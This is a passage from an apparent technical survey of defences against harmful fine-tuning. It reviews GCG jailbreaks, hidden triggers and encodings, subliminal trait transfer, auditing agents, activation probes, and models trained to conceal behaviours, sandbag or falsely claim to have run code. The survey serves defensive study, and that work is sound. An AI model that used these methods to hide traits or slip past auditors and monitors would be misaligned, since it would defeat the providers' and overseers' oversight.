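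They fine-tuned several small models on both versions and attacked them with GCG, an automated method that searches for a string of characters to add to a harmful request so that the model complies. The paper's headline figure, a reduction of up to 22% in the attack's success rate, is relative. For Qwen 3 1.7B, the rate fell from 47.7% to 37.0%, or 10.7 percentage points. It fell from 38.0% to 30.3% for Llama 3.2 1B and from 48.3% to 41.3% for OLMo 2 1B. For a larger model, Llama 3.1 8B, it fell from 11.7% to 7.0%, although removing a random fifth of the data alone lowered it to 9.7%.

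A judge that scored the content of each row did worse. Removing the 20% it chose barely changed Qwen's rate, which was 47.3%. Scores on general knowledge, mathematics and programming stayed mostly similar after gradient filtering, so the improvement did not come from making the models less capable.

Removing more data did not always help. For Llama 3.2 1B, the success rate of the attack depended on the share removed as follows:

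| Share of Tulu 3 removed | Content judge chose the rows | Gradient score chose the rows |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 38.0% | 38.0% |
| 5% | 36.3% | 35.0% |
| 10% | 35.0% | 33.7% |
| 20% | 39.0% | 30.3% |
| 40% | 43.0% | 39.0% |

A likely reason for the reversal is that both filters eventually remove rows that support safety. The gradient filter removed 39% of one subset built around harmful requests, and one of the removed rows that Reddy and colleagues print is a plain refusal. Like a content classifier, a gradient filter could therefore remove refusals that customers upload to make a model safer.

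The SafeTulu filter ranks rows and always removes a fifth of them, whether or not the file is harmful. That is reasonable for a company cleaning its own training data, but a fine-tuning service would need a cutoff that harmless files rarely exceed, and the SafeTulu experiments don't provide one. Reddy and colleagues also didn't test the filter on data written in the model's own style.

### Scores from internal activity

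Another kind of score needs less computation and uses the model's activations, the numbers that pass between its layers while it reads a text. *DataShield* (June 2026) finds that ordinary fine-tuning makes a model more compliant, so it scores each row by how compliant the answer looks in the model's activations.

The reference set consists of 100 harmful requests, each with one harmful answer and one refusal. DataShield averages the activations over each answer, then subtracts the average for refusals from the average for harmful answers. The result is a direction $v$ in which activations move when the model complies. It does this at the layer where the two kinds of answer are easiest to tell apart. If $h(x,a)$ is the average activation while the model reads answer $a$ to prompt $x$, and $a_0$ is the answer the original model would have given, the score is

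$$\text{shift}=\left(h(x,a)-h(x,a_0)\right)\cdot v$$

A positive score means that the uploaded answer lies further towards compliance than the model's own.

The ranking worked well on ordinary data. Llama 3 8B answered 12.75% of one set of harmful requests before fine-tuning. Training on 1,000 random Dolly rows raised this to 37.0%, the 1,000 highest-scoring rows raised it to 91.0%, and the 1,000 lowest-scoring rows lowered it to 2.0%. Training on the 1,000 rows that the classifier Llama Guard 3 scored highest raised the rate to 82.5%, but the 1,000 it scored lowest still raised it to 66.75%, so a low score from the classifier did not guarantee safety. Not every high-scoring row was innocent, as one published example explains how to fake a fever to skip school.

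Filtering helped less than these extremes suggest. After training on 10,000 Alpaca rows, Llama 3.1 8B answered 61.75% of the harmful requests. Removing the 20% of rows with the highest scores cut this to 32.5%. With Llama 3 and Dolly, the same procedure only reduced the rate from 79% to 60%. The original model's rate was 12.75%. The method of He and colleagues left the rate at 78.5%. DataShield was also faster, taking half an hour to sort 10,000 rows on one chip, compared with three and a half hours for their method.

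High scores went mostly to open-ended questions with long answers, and low scores to classification and information extraction tasks. A provider that filtered this way would remove more data from a customer building a conversational assistant than from one sorting invoices.

Chen, Arditi and colleagues (2025) applied a similar idea to character traits, using persona vectors. A persona vector is a direction that separates answers showing a trait, such as sycophancy, from answers that don't. To screen training data, they calculate the projection difference, which has the same form as the DataShield score but uses the trait's direction as $v$. The reference set consists of contrasting answers for one trait. A provider can calculate the difference for a single row or average it over the file, and can also use the vectors to help test the model after training.

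### What these scores give for own-style data

Suppose a customer uploads the original model's own ordinary answers. The uploaded answer $a$ and the comparison answer $a_0$ are then two draws from the same source, so on average their activations are equal:

$$\mathbb{E}\left[h(x,a)\cdot v\right]-\mathbb{E}\left[h(x,a_0)\cdot v\right]=0$$

This holds for every direction $v$. Single rows still vary by chance, but over 1,000 independent rows the average difference would typically be only about 4.5% of the spread between single answers. This is a deduction from the formula, not an experimental result. Zero is also the correct result for such a file. GPT-4o showed zero or almost zero misalignment after Betley and colleagues fine-tuned it on number lists it had written itself, with no instruction or only an instruction to be helpful.

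Gradient scores have a similar property. The gradients of a plain sample of the model's own answers are zero on average, so their dot product with any reference gradient is also zero on average. He and colleagues scale each gradient to the same length, which makes the cancellation inexact.

In practice, DataShield may not give a score of zero to an answer the original model wrote. Generating a fresh answer for every row takes a lot of compute, so DataShield replaces $h(x,a_0)$ with the activation at the last token of the prompt. A long, helpful answer from the original model could then score high, which would be a false alarm. The evidence for this shortcut is a correlation above 0.9 between these scores and compliance, but it was computed on averages for whole datasets, so it doesn't show that the shortcut is accurate for single rows. The *DataShield* experiments used only Alpaca and Dolly,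 which the tested models did not write.

The projection difference should work when a customer has collected the rare harmful answers that the original model gave. A fresh answer to the same request would usually be a refusal, so the difference would be large. This is also an inference, but it relies on the contrast between harmful answers and refusals, which DataShield measures well.

Answers from an altered copy of the model are harder to screen. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* reports a test similar to an averaged projection difference. The researchers gave a teacher a liking for an animal by adding a vector to its activations, then had it write lists of numbers. They compared the original model's average activations on 512 of these lists with its average activations on 512 ordinary lists it had written itself. The difference did not correlate with the added vector,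 even though the researchers knew which direction to check. The original model apparently processes the lists only as numbers, with nothing about animals in its activations.

In Gemma, the average gradient on the lists correlated clearly with the right animal's vector, and in Llama the correlation was weaker. Blank and colleagues likewise found that the gradients of such data had a small but consistent component along the teacher's vector. But when the teacher had received its trait through an instruction, which is the method open to any customer, neither activations nor gradients gave any usable sign of the animal.

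*Can Data Attribution Filter Out Subliminal Learning?* (Weckbecker, Jena et al., 2026) tested gradient scores on data written in the model's own style. Teacher models that had been both fine-tuned and instructed to prefer an animal wrote number lists for students in three model families. The researchers scored the lists by their similarity to answers naming the animal. They then trained new students on the highest-scoring and lowest-scoring lists to see whether higher-scoring lists passed on more of the preference.

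The results depended on the model and the animal. For a preference for dogs in Qwen2.5-3B, the best method, EK-FAC, separated the rows well. Training on the top-scoring 30% of rows produced the full effect, and students trained on only the lowest-scoring rows showed a weaker preference for dogs than the original model did. The separation was much weaker for elephants. In OLMo-3-7B, row scores were close to useless for every animal except dogs.

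Scoring single tokens worked better than scoring whole rows. The signal seems to lie in a small share of tokens scattered over many rows, so averaging over a row dilutes it. A provider could exclude suspicious tokens from the training loss and still train on the rest of the row.

Plain gradient similarity was the weakest approach, with no statistically significant effect in more than a third of the settings. EK-FAC includes a kind of curvature correction that SimpleLoRIF leaves out. Weckbecker and colleagues did not test SimpleLoRIF, but their results give reason to doubt that it would do well on this sort of data.

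Their setting also made the defender's task easier, because they knew which animal to look for and took the gradients from a model that already preferred it. Row scores are also limited because a row's effect can depend on the rest of the file, as in the homeopathic learning that Clarke and colleagues found.

### Searching for an unknown trait

All the scores described so far need examples of the harm in question. *From Data to Behavior* (2026) proposes the broader task of predicting, before training, whether a whole dataset will cause unintended behaviour. It leaves identifying individual rows to later research. Its method uses the average internal representation of the dataset, so it could also be affected by the missing signal in averaged activations.

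*Defence against the dark arts of distillation* (Egan, Gilligan-Lee and colleagues, 2026) proposes a method that needs no reference set of harmful examples. It requires several datasets from the same teacher, on different tasks. The provider fine-tunes a separate copy of the original model on each dataset and records how the weights change. Skills such as summarising should appear strongly in some of these changes and weakly in others, while a trait of the teacher should appear about equally in all of them.

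Write $\bar\Delta$ for the average weight change and $S$ for the table of variances and covariances between datasets. The estimated direction of the trait is

$$\hat u\propto S^{-1}\bar\Delta$$

For directions that vary independently, the estimate is each direction's average divided by its variance. Suppose the trait averages 1 with a variance of 0.01, and a useful skill averages 5 with a variance of 4. The ratios are 100 and 1.25, so the estimate points almost entirely towards the trait, even though the skill changed the weights far more.

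Egan and colleagues tested this on own-style data, using Qwen2.5-7B and ten tasks that included number lists, code and news summaries. For each task, they estimated the direction from the other nine and removed it from the fine-tuned model. This eliminated the animal preference with little effect on task performance. When they exaggerated the direction instead, the model mentioned the animal in answers to unrelated questions, such as one about the capital of France. A reviewer could therefore identify the trait without guessing it first.

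A fine-tuning service usually receives one file for one task, which gives only one weight change. Splitting the file would probably not help, because all the parts would share the task as well as the trait. The method suits a customer who submits many different jobs, or a company that trains a new model on an older one's output. The method always returns some direction, even when there is no trait to find, so a person has to examine the result. Egan and colleagues tested only animal preferences that were always active, and left triggered traits to future work.

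## What do tests of the fine-tuned model catch?

A test after fine-tuning measures what the model does, so it doesn't matter how ordinary the training answers looked or which model wrote them. For example, a list of numbers written by a teacher model that loves owls contains nothing about owls, but a provider can ask the student model trained on it to name its favourite animal. The provider also doesn't have to predict the effect of the data, as it would if it used gradient or activation scores.

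The test still has to include a prompt that brings the behaviour out. If a model misbehaves on a share $p$ of a certain kind of prompt, the chance that $n$ independent prompts of that kind all miss the behaviour is

$$(1-p)^n$$

Qi and colleagues' list of harmful requests (now known as HEx-PHI) has 330 prompts. A test of that length has a 3.6% chance of missing a behaviour that appears on 1% of such prompts, and a 72% chance of missing one that appears on 0.1% of them. If the behaviour needs a trigger that no test prompt contains, adding more prompts without the trigger doesn't help.

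### Triggers and special formats

Standard tests such as Microsoft's have this weakness, because questions that suit every customer are unlikely to contain one customer's trigger. The student that answered Michael in German would have passed any test that didn't mention the name.

A provider could repeat the test with many possible triggers, but running 330 requests with each of 10,000 common names would mean generating 3.3 million answers. The trigger might also be a phrase, a system prompt or an unusual way of writing the request.

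The training file is the best place to look for a trigger, because a model can hardly learn to respond to one that never appears in its training data. A tester who reads the file first has far fewer things to try, so reading and testing work better together, even when neither reveals much alone.

### An auditor with the file and both models

In *Detecting Adversarial Fine-tuning with Auditing Agents*, Egler, Schulman and Carlini tested this combination. Their auditing agent was Claude Sonnet 4, an Anthropic model from 2025, with instructions and tools but no extra training. It could use six tools in any order:

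- view one line of the training file at a time
- get a summary of the whole file from a cheaper model, which reads 100 examples at a time and copies out suspicious lines
- send the same prompt to the original and fine-tuned models and compare the replies
- run Python code, mainly to encode and decode text
- run the 330 HEx-PHI requests and see the harmful-response rate
- run those requests in an adapted form, for example with the customer's system prompt or a suspected trigger added to each one

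When it had enough evidence, the auditor gave the job a risk score from 0 to 10. Scores of 0 to 2 meant minimal risk, and 9 or 10 meant severe and systematic safety failures. A provider would then choose the score at which to raise an alarm.

Egler and colleagues tested the auditor on 13 models they had fine-tuned through OpenAI's service, eight harmful and five harmless. Several of the harmful models misbehaved only with a particular system prompt, trigger or encoding. The others included one whose training file was 99% ordinary data, one trained on insecure code, and one that had learned subliminally from a misaligned teacher.

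OpenAI's moderation tool flagged nothing in most of the harmful files. The largest numbers of flags came from HelpSteer, an ordinary public dataset included in two of those files. The tool flagged 10.75% of HelpSteer's rows but none of the harmful rows hidden among them.

The harmless set was also difficult, consisting of Alpaca, HelpSteer, questions about proteins and disease, text in Kashmiri, and the teaching version of the insecure code. The auditor examined every model 20 times with each combination of tools, which gave 160 audits of harmful models and 100 of harmless ones per combination. The study included more than 1,400 audits in total.

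### What the auditor detected

The table gives the detection rate at three false positive rates.

| What the auditor could use | 0% | 1% | 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed list of requests | 0.6% | 19.4% | 29.4% |
| Questions to both models | 0% | 1.4% | 6.9% |
| Training data | 18.1% | 23.1% | 43.1% |
| Data and questions | 5.6% | 20.3% | 40.4% |
| Data, questions and fixed list | 1.9% | 35.6% | 58.8% |
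| Data, questions and adapted list | 45.3% | 47.7% | 57.6% |
| Data, questions and file summary | 41.9% | 43.7% | 51.1% |
| Data, questions, adapted list and summary | 0% | 4.2% | 59.5% |
| All tools, including Python | 6.2% | 56.2% | 60.1% |
| Ten audits with data and questions, reviewed by an eleventh | 49.4% | 50.7% | 55.8% |

Questioning the models without seeing the data was almost useless, because the auditor didn't know what to ask. At a 1% false positive rate, the fixed list alone caught 19.4% of the harmful cases, reading the data alone caught 23.1%, and all the tools together caught 56.2%. The file summary made it possible to find the harmful 1% in the mostly ordinary file, since an auditor viewing single lines would probably never reach it.

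The 1% column is less reliable than the 5% column because 1% of 100 harmless audits is a single audit. With all tools, the alarm threshold was a score of 9, and avoiding that one false alarm would have cut the detection rate from 56.2% to 6.2%. In the row above, the rate rises from 4.2% to 59.5% between the second and third columns. In the 5% column, every combination that added a list of requests or a summary to the data and questions had a higher detection rate than reading the data alone.

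Repeating the audit removed much of this instability. For the last row of the table, an eleventh auditor received the conclusions of ten earlier audits and could open their full transcripts and investigate further before giving the only score used. It caught 49.4% of the harmful cases without a false alarm, compared with 5.6% for a single auditor with the same tools, probably because it could compare one alarming report with nine others on the same model.

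With access to all tools, the auditor caught each of the eight harmful models at least some of the time. It often worked out how the model had learned to misbehave and confirmed this by getting a harmful reply from it. It also learned encodings from a few lines of the file and wrote its own questions in them.

Subliminal learning had the lowest detection rate. When the auditor did catch it, this was often because of the strict numbers-only instructions in the file's prompts. The auditor suspected they were a trick for getting past refusals, reused the wording, and got harmful answers. This was partly luck, since a file of everyday instructions and answers in the model's own style would not contain such a hint.

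The choice of auditor also mattered. With only data and questions, OpenAI's o3 caught 16.6% at a 1% false positive rate, and Sonnet 4 caught 20.3%. Qwen 2.5 72B rarely brought out the harmful behaviour. Today's models are much more capable than Sonnet 4 and would probably catch more, but a stronger auditor would also find more faults in harmless models.

An attacker could also try to mislead the auditor through the training file. Egler and colleagues tried to distract the auditor and failed, but they expect that a more sophisticated attacker might succeed.

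### How many alarms would be right?

A 1% false positive rate sounds low, but its effect depends on how rare harmful jobs are. If a share $\pi$ of jobs is harmful, the detection rate is $d$ and the false positive rate is $f$, then the share of alarms that are right is

$$\frac{\pi d}{\pi d+(1-\pi)f}$$

No provider publishes $\pi$. If, for illustration, 10 jobs in 10,000 were harmful, the auditor with all tools would catch about 6 and raise about 100 false alarms, so about one alarm in 19 would be correct.

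| Setting | Harmful jobs caught | False alarms | Alarms that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed list, 1% false positive rate | 1.9 | 100 | 1 in 52 |
| Training data, 1% | 2.3 | 100 | 1 in 44 |
| All tools, 1% | 5.6 | 100 | 1 in 19 |
| All tools, 5% | 6.0 | 500 | 1 in 84 |

Accepting a 5% false positive rate would add 400 false alarms and catch, on average, fewer than 0.5 more harmful jobs. If harmful jobs were ten times as common, about 36% of the alarms at the 1% setting would be correct, so a provider needs some estimate of $\pi$ before it can judge any of these settings.

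The true false positive rate is also uncertain. If the 100 audits were independent, one false alarm would be compatible with a rate anywhere from about 0.03% to 5.4%. More than two in three alarms would be right at the lowest rate, but only one in 97 at the highest. The real range is wider still, because the audits covered only five models. The rate for the eleven-audit method is uncertain too, since zero false alarms in 100 audits would still allow a rate of up to 3%, or about 300 false alarms in 10,000 jobs.

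At a detection rate of 56.2%, the false positive rate would have to be about 0.056% for half the alarms to be correct. Showing this with reasonable confidence would take about 5,300 audits of harmless fine-tuning jobs with no false alarms. A provider with years of past jobs could run this test, but few outside researchers could.

### Reviewing the alarms

Blocking every flagged job automatically would turn away about 100 honest customers to stop six harmful ones, so a person has to review the alarms. If each review took two hours, 106 alarms would take about 211 hours, or 38 hours for every harmful job found.

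Checking the auditor's report should take less time than reading the whole file. The report contains the suspected pattern, the prompts the auditor used and the replies it received. A reviewer can send the same prompts to the original and fine-tuned models to see whether the problem is real and whether it was there before training. A gradient score or a blocked upload with no explanation gives a reviewer much less to check.

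Some customers would still trigger alarms repeatedly. The auditor gave the protein dataset high scores because it mistook the material for false medical information. It could flag a medical research company's data for the same reason at every upload, just as a content classifier keeps rejecting forum moderators' files. A reviewer who knows the subject could clear such a customer once and record the reason for next time.

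Audits cost far less than fine-tuning. An average audit with data and questions took about 24 turns and several minutes, and cost about $1, while an average fine-tuning job cost $120. Auditing 10,000 jobs once would therefore cost about $10,000. The eleven-audit method would cost at least $110,000, still less than a tenth of the price of the jobs. A provider could save money by repeating the audit only for jobs that looked suspicious the first time. But if the first audit used data and questions with a 5% false positive rate, the detection rate could not exceed about 40%, because the harmful jobs it missed would not be audited again.

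### Harmless jobs that do weaken safety

Some of the false alarms in the study were debatable. The model trained on Kashmiri text sometimes answered harmful requests, although its answers were not very helpful or coherent. Qi and colleagues had found that training on Alpaca can also weaken refusals. Egler and colleagues counted alarms about these models as false because nobody had intended harm, and they attribute part of the error rate to such cases.

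Whether a model is safe to host is a separate question from whether the customer meant harm. If a model loses its refusals by accident, the provider has good reason to hold it back, but not to ban the customer. A provider that only wants to know whether the model is safe would count some of these alarms as correct, and would have to expect many more of them because ordinary data weaken refusals so often.

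The auditor's single score combines the change in safety with signs of intent. A provider could ask for a separate score for each. The first could trigger an automatic repair or retraining, and only the second would need an investigator. Comparing the fine-tuned model with the original is essential for the first score, because a persistent auditor can get harmful answers out of almost any model.

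### When the same data pass and then fail

In *Fine tuned model failing on safety evals*, a discussion on OpenAI's developer forum, a customer reported that a GPT-4.1 mini fine-tuned to plan the steps of a data analysis had failed OpenAI's safety test. The customer then retrained on an older dataset that had passed before, with the same settings and the same seed (the number that fixes the random choices in training), and this time it failed. Someone replied that OpenAI had rolled out an update to prevent this from happening again, and that new jobs should work.

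The reply suggests a fault or a change in OpenAI's test rather than bad luck, but it is one customer's account, and chance could produce the same experience. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) measured 150 fine-tuned versions of two models. Their harmfulness scores often varied substantially with the random seed used in training, even when the data and other settings were the same, and with the temperature, the setting that controls how randomly a model picks its words.

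Chance affects the result most when a model's rate of harmful answers is near the threshold. If a model gives harmful answers to 4% of requests and a test of 330 requests fails models above 5%, the model would fail roughly one run in six, even if nobody retrained it. A provider could retest borderline models with more requests before blocking them, which takes little extra work and would keep some customers' models from being blocked by chance.

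### Persona features

A model's activations can change before its answers do. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, looked for such changes in GPT-4o. They used a sparse autoencoder, a small network that breaks an activation $h$ into a sum of directions $d_i$:

$$h\approx b+\sum_i f_i(h)\,d_i$$

Here $b$ is a constant, and only a few of the strengths $f_i(h)$ are nonzero at a time. Each direction is called a feature, and researchers can often tell what it stands for from the texts that activate it most.

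The researchers measured how much the activation of each of 2.1 million features increased after fine-tuning on bad advice or insecure code. From the 1,000 most promising features, they selected ten that strongly controlled misalignment. Adding the direction for one of these features to the original model's activations made the model misaligned, and subtracting it from a misaligned model's activations made that model less misaligned. The most effective feature, called "toxic persona", responds to quotations from morally questionable characters. In the main comparison, the increase in this feature's activation separated all the misaligned models from all the aligned ones.

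This result is relevant to own-style data because GPT-4o wrote both the correct and the incorrect answers that the researchers used to fine-tune it, so style did little to distinguish them. But the incorrect answers contained visible mistakes, so the test doesn't show that the feature would respond to number lists.

The feature also responded to a smaller share of bad training examples than the behavioural test did. Its activation rose substantially when only 5% of the examples were bad, while the test still found 0% misalignment. The test first detected misalignment at 25% bad examples for health advice and 75% for code. In a separate experiment, the feature was also more active in a model that had learned to cheat on programming tasks, though that model also scored 0% on the main test.

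Wang and colleagues describe their setting as fairly easy because they already knew the behaviour, had prompts that brought it out, and compared models before and after a short, narrow fine-tuning run. When they ranked features using only the training data, the toxic persona feature and three sarcasm features still appeared in the top 100. Someone would have to inspect those 100 features without knowing which mattered.

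### Probes while the model is in use

A probe is a simpler way to read activations. It is a small classifier that turns an activation $h$ into a probability of harm, in this form:

$$P(\text{harm})=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(w\cdot h+c)}}$$

Training sets the direction $w$ and the constant $c$ from labelled examples. In *Towards Safeguarding LLM Fine-tuning APIs against Cipher Attacks*, Youstra and colleagues (2025) trained such a probe on activations from many fine-tuned copies of Llama 3.1 70B. Some copies had learned ordinary tasks, and others had learned to answer harmful requests written in an encoding.

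On encoded harmful requests, the probe's accuracy ranged from 96.8% to 100%, including on encodings absent from its training. OpenAI's moderation tool scored between 0% and 0.2% on the same sets. A separate large model that read the requests did well on most encodings but scored only 45.8% on one. The probe probably does better because the fine-tuned model has to understand an encoded request to answer it, and its activations reflect that understanding. A probe trained only on plain text did not generalise well, but adding one family of encodings to its training data greatly improved it.

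The probe checks requests while customers are using the model. The provider doesn't need to search for a trigger, because anyone who wants the harmful behaviour has to supply it. However, the provider has already released the model by then and must check every request. On one set of ordinary tasks, the probe was wrong 0.4% of the time, a rate that would produce 4,000 wrong verdicts in a million requests. Youstra and colleagues didn't test attackers who knew about the probe and tried to avoid it.

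### Comparing activations before and after training

Probes and persona features need examples of the harm or of the behaviour. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, used neither. They ran the original and the fine-tuned model on 10,000 unrelated texts and averaged the difference in activations at each of the first five tokens:

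$$\bar\delta_j=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\left(h^{\text{fine-tuned}}_j(x_n)-h^{\text{original}}_j(x_n)\right)$$

They then translated the average into words and also added it to the fine-tuned model's activations while the model wrote. In one example, Qwen2.5-7B had acquired a preference for cats from fine-tuning on number lists. The translated words included "cat", "tiger" and "kitty", and adding the average turned a joke about a barista and a physicist into one about cat coffee.

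An AI agent that received these results identified the broad purpose of the training for 30 of 33 models, or 91%. The best agent without them did so for 39%, though it could send ten times as many prompts. For the cat-loving model, the agent found the right answer without asking any questions. This success on own-style data is notable because the auditor that Egler and colleagues built rarely caught subliminal learning, but it involves only one model with one simple trait.

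A possible explanation is that students copy their teachers at the level of individual activations, as *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* finds. The trait would then leave a trace in the student's activations even though the original model processes the lists as plain numbers.

Mixing in ordinary data can hide the trace. When Minder and colleagues added one unrelated text for every ten training texts, the signal became much weaker. With equal amounts of unrelated and training texts, none of the agents reached an average grade above 2 out of 5. This is worrying because in homeopathic learning, adding ordinary lists made a triggered trait stronger. The same ordinary data might both strengthen a trait and hide it from this check, though neither study tested this.

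### Comparing output scores

Kocher, West and colleagues (2026), in *Diff Mining*, developed a method that copes better with diluted data. It compares logits, the raw scores from which a model calculates the probability of each possible next token. For token $v$ after text $x$, the difference is

$$\Delta^v(x)=\ell^v_{\text{fine-tuned}}(x)-\ell^v_{\text{original}}(x)$$

At each position in a collection of ordinary web text, the method lists the tokens whose scores rose most. It then finds the tokens that appear on these lists most often.

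Comparing the model's logits before and after fine-tuning can reveal changes too small to notice in its replies. If training raises the probability of "cat" from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 5,000, a tester would have to read a huge number of replies to notice. But the logit for "cat" rises by about 0.69, the natural logarithm of 2, if the other logits stay much the same. A single comparison shows this rise even if the model never writes the word.

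*Diff Mining* found significantly more relevant tokens than activation differences did at every level of dilution, up to two parts unrelated data to one part training data. On models with dozens of planted biases, it found words related to about a third of them in one pass. A second version, which groups tokens that rise together, separated a model's training on cake recipes from its training on computer code. The method still needs ordinary text that resembles the situation in which a behaviour appears. Kocher and colleagues needed text in several languages to find some behaviours that depended on the prompt's language.

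These words, like the prompts that Hu and colleagues recovered from number lists, only describe a change, and someone still has to decide whether the change is harmful.

### Scoring the change for harm

*CANARY* (Parekh, 2026) tries to detect harmful fine-tuning from changes in the model's activations. The method passes the difference in activations through a sparse autoencoder, removes features linked to writing style, and scores the size of what remains. On a small Qwen model, it separated fine-tunes containing 1% harmful medical advice from clean ones with an AUC of 1.000. A method that exaggerates differences in the model's output found nothing until the harmful share reached 7.5%. Training on a harmless legal persona or random tokens didn't raise the *CANARY* score, so the method was not simply reacting to any change.

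The four models had at most 2 billion parameters each, and only three reached an AUC of at least 0.95 when 5% of the data was harmful. Parekh's formula gives a limit of about 4.5% for one model. The method also needs a clean fine-tuned model from the same subject area for comparison, which a provider rarely has for a new customer.

Two other studies look at the changed weights directly. *Harmful SFT Leaves a Continuous Trace in LLM Checkpoint Updates* (2026) compares a model's weight changes with those of reference models fine-tuned on harmful or harmless data. For a Llama model, four references worked almost as well as 16. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) compares a student's weight changes with directions for particular words in the original model, and identifies subliminally acquired traits without the training data. A provider could use this method when the contents of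 an own-style file reveal nothing, provided the trait corresponds to a word.

### Do internal tools help an auditor?

A method can give good results on its own and still be of little use to an auditor. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built 56 models with 14 kinds of hidden behaviour, such as opposing AI regulation or flattering users, and trained them not to admit it. An AI agent investigated each model with one of 13 sets of tools, then made ten guesses about the hidden behaviour. It succeeded if any guess was right.

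The agent succeeded 35.5% of the time with ordinary chat alone. The best tool raised this to 58.0% by having a second model write many varied openings for the target model to continue. Tools that read or changed activations helped less, and one intended to make models more honest lowered the rate to 22.3%. Agents sometimes ignored a useful tool, mistook noise for evidence, or guessed wrong despite good evidence.

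In *AuditBench*, models trained on example conversations were harder to audit than models trained on documents describing the behaviour. This is a problem for fine-tuning services, where customers normally upload example conversations. The success rates can't be compared with the detection rates of Egler and colleagues, because the agent in *AuditBench* had no training file to read and every model had a hidden behaviour.

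### Making the model describe its training

In *Introspection Adapters*, Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained an adapter, a small set of added weights, that makes a fine-tuned model report what it has learned. They fine-tuned hundreds of copies of one original model, each with a known behaviour, then trained a single adapter that made any of these copies describe its behaviour. A provider could prepare such an adapter once for each original model and attach it to every customer's fine-tuned model.

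Most of the training copies were fine-tuned on data in the model's own style, since the original model wrote the answers when instructed to behave in a certain way. Qwen3 14B correctly described behaviours held out from the adapter's training 77.3% of the time, compared with 37.7% for the 0.6-billion-parameter version. The fine-tuning answers usually showed the behaviour itself, so the figures are little evidence of how well the method works on data unrelated to the behaviour, such as number lists.

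On the *AuditBench* models, an agent with the adapter succeeded 59% of the time. Shenoy and colleagues give 53% for the next-best method, but Sheshadri and colleagues report 58.0% for their best tool, so the adapter's lead may be as small as one point. The adapter also revealed harmful behaviour in seven of nine models that answered encoded harmful requests, in at least one of five attempts per model. Its average success rate was 57.8%. Its descriptions included the lost refusals but never the encoding.

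Such reports need checking. In a test for models that deliberately underperform, the adapter produced reports of this behaviour in 33.0% of answers from two models that had it and 15.8% of answers from comparable models that didn't. A provider could use each report to decide what to test next.

### Testing how quickly a model learns harm

The most recent of these methods does not need the trigger. Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*, briefly train a suspect model on examples that openly show a behaviour, but let only a small share of its trainable weights change. A model that already has the behaviour in some hidden situation needs little change to show it everywhere, while a model without it has to learn it from scratch.

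If $e(p)$ is the score for the behaviour after training a share $p$ of the weights, the measure is

$$R=\frac{e(p)}{e(1)}$$

A value near 1 means that the limited training worked almost as well as full training, which suggests that the behaviour was already there. If the share is too small, neither model learns anything, and if it is too large, both learn equally well. Shares between 3% and 25% usually worked best.

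The researchers tested five models that misbehaved only when the system prompt said that nobody would review the answers. Ten prompting methods failed to distinguish these models from harmless controls, but limited training separated all five pairs. Limited training also worked on a behaviour that nobody had planted: Qwen3.6-35B-A3B sometimes falsely claims to have run code. With 5% of the trainable weights, the model's $R$ was 0.64 for this behaviour and 0.00 for angry outbursts and for recommending hard drugs, neither of which an extensive search had found in the model.

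A fine-tuning service still has the original model, which is the ideal control. It could train both models on a few kinds of harm and see whether the customer's version learns any of them faster. The tester has to guess the behaviour, but a provider cares about far fewer harms than there are possible triggers. Harmless fine-tuning that weakened a model's refusals might also make it learn faster and raise a false alarm. Kane and colleagues haven't yet compared the method with other audits in a realistic setting, so its false positive rate on ordinary customers' models is unknown.

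## Can training itself be made to resist harmful data?

Harmful data is hard to detect when it is written in the model's own style, so a provider could stop trying to identify harmful files and instead train in a way that preserves the model's refusals whatever the file contains. The provider chooses the loss and can add its own examples, and the customer controls neither. No file has to be rejected, so the forum moderators whose files classifiers keep rejecting could still get a model, though it might learn less of what they paid for.

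### Mixing in safety examples

In *Safety-Tuned LLaMAs* (2023), Bianchi, Suzgun and colleagues proposed mixing a small number of harmful requests, paired with safe answers, into the customer's data. This works while harmful rows are rare. In *SafeGrad* (2025), Yi, Li and colleagues tested it with 100 safety examples and customer files of 1,000 rows. When 5% of the rows were harmful, the safety examples reduced the fine-tuned model's harmful-response rate from 34.9% to 3.1%. When 25% were harmful, they reduced it only from 53.8% to 37.5%.

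The choice of safety examples also matters. In *GR-SAP*, Fang, Zhou and Chen (2026) had each model write its own, so data in the model's own style serve as a defence. The model invents requests on safety topics and answers them, a second model flags the unsafe answers, and the researchers replace those with safe ones. These examples make up 10% of the training data. Across five harmless fine-tuning tasks, such as school mathematics and medical questions, adding them lowered Llama 3's average harmful-response rate from 6.28% to 0.58%. Adding BeaverTails, a public safety dataset, instead raised it to 31.60%. For OLMo 2, the one model whose original safety data are public, the self-written examples worked about as well as the originals (0.50% and 0.60% respectively).

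Training on a model's own answers anchors it to its earlier behaviour. If $p_0$ is the original model and $p_\theta$ the model in training, the average loss on a plain sample of the original's answers to a prompt $x$ is

$$-\sum_a p_0(a\mid x)\log p_\theta(a\mid x)=D(p_0\,\|\,p_\theta)+\text{constant}$$

The KL divergence $D$ starts at zero and grows as the customer's data change the model, so these examples pull the model back toward its original behavior, including its old mistakes. Llama 3's rate fell only to 5.91% with uncorrected answers and to 4.99% when the unsafe answers were left out, so most of the improvement came from the corrections. Adding more safety data did not always help. On one set of test requests, raising its share from 10% to 30% increased Llama 3's rate from 0.86% to 8.07%.

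In *In-Training Defenses Against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models*, Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues (2025) selected ordinary, well-behaved answers that had much higher perplexity (were much less probable) under misaligned models than under the aligned model. They mixed these at a rate of 5% into files of subtly bad advice or insecure code. Misaligned answers to general questions fell by an average of 94.3% for Qwen2.5-7B. However, a model trained on bad medical advice still gave misaligned answers to 52% of medical questions, the same share as without the defence. The researchers wanted to preserve what a model learns from the customer's file about the file's own subject, but a provider would hardly want to host a model that gives such medical answers.

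### Gradient surgery

Mixing fails with many harmful rows because the customer's examples and the safety examples pull the weights in opposite directions. Yi and colleagues remove the part of the customer's update that conflicts. At each training step they calculate the gradient $g_c$ on some of the customer's rows and the gradient $g_s$ on some safety examples. If the dot product of the two is negative, a step that helps the customer's task would make safety worse, and they replace $g_c$ with

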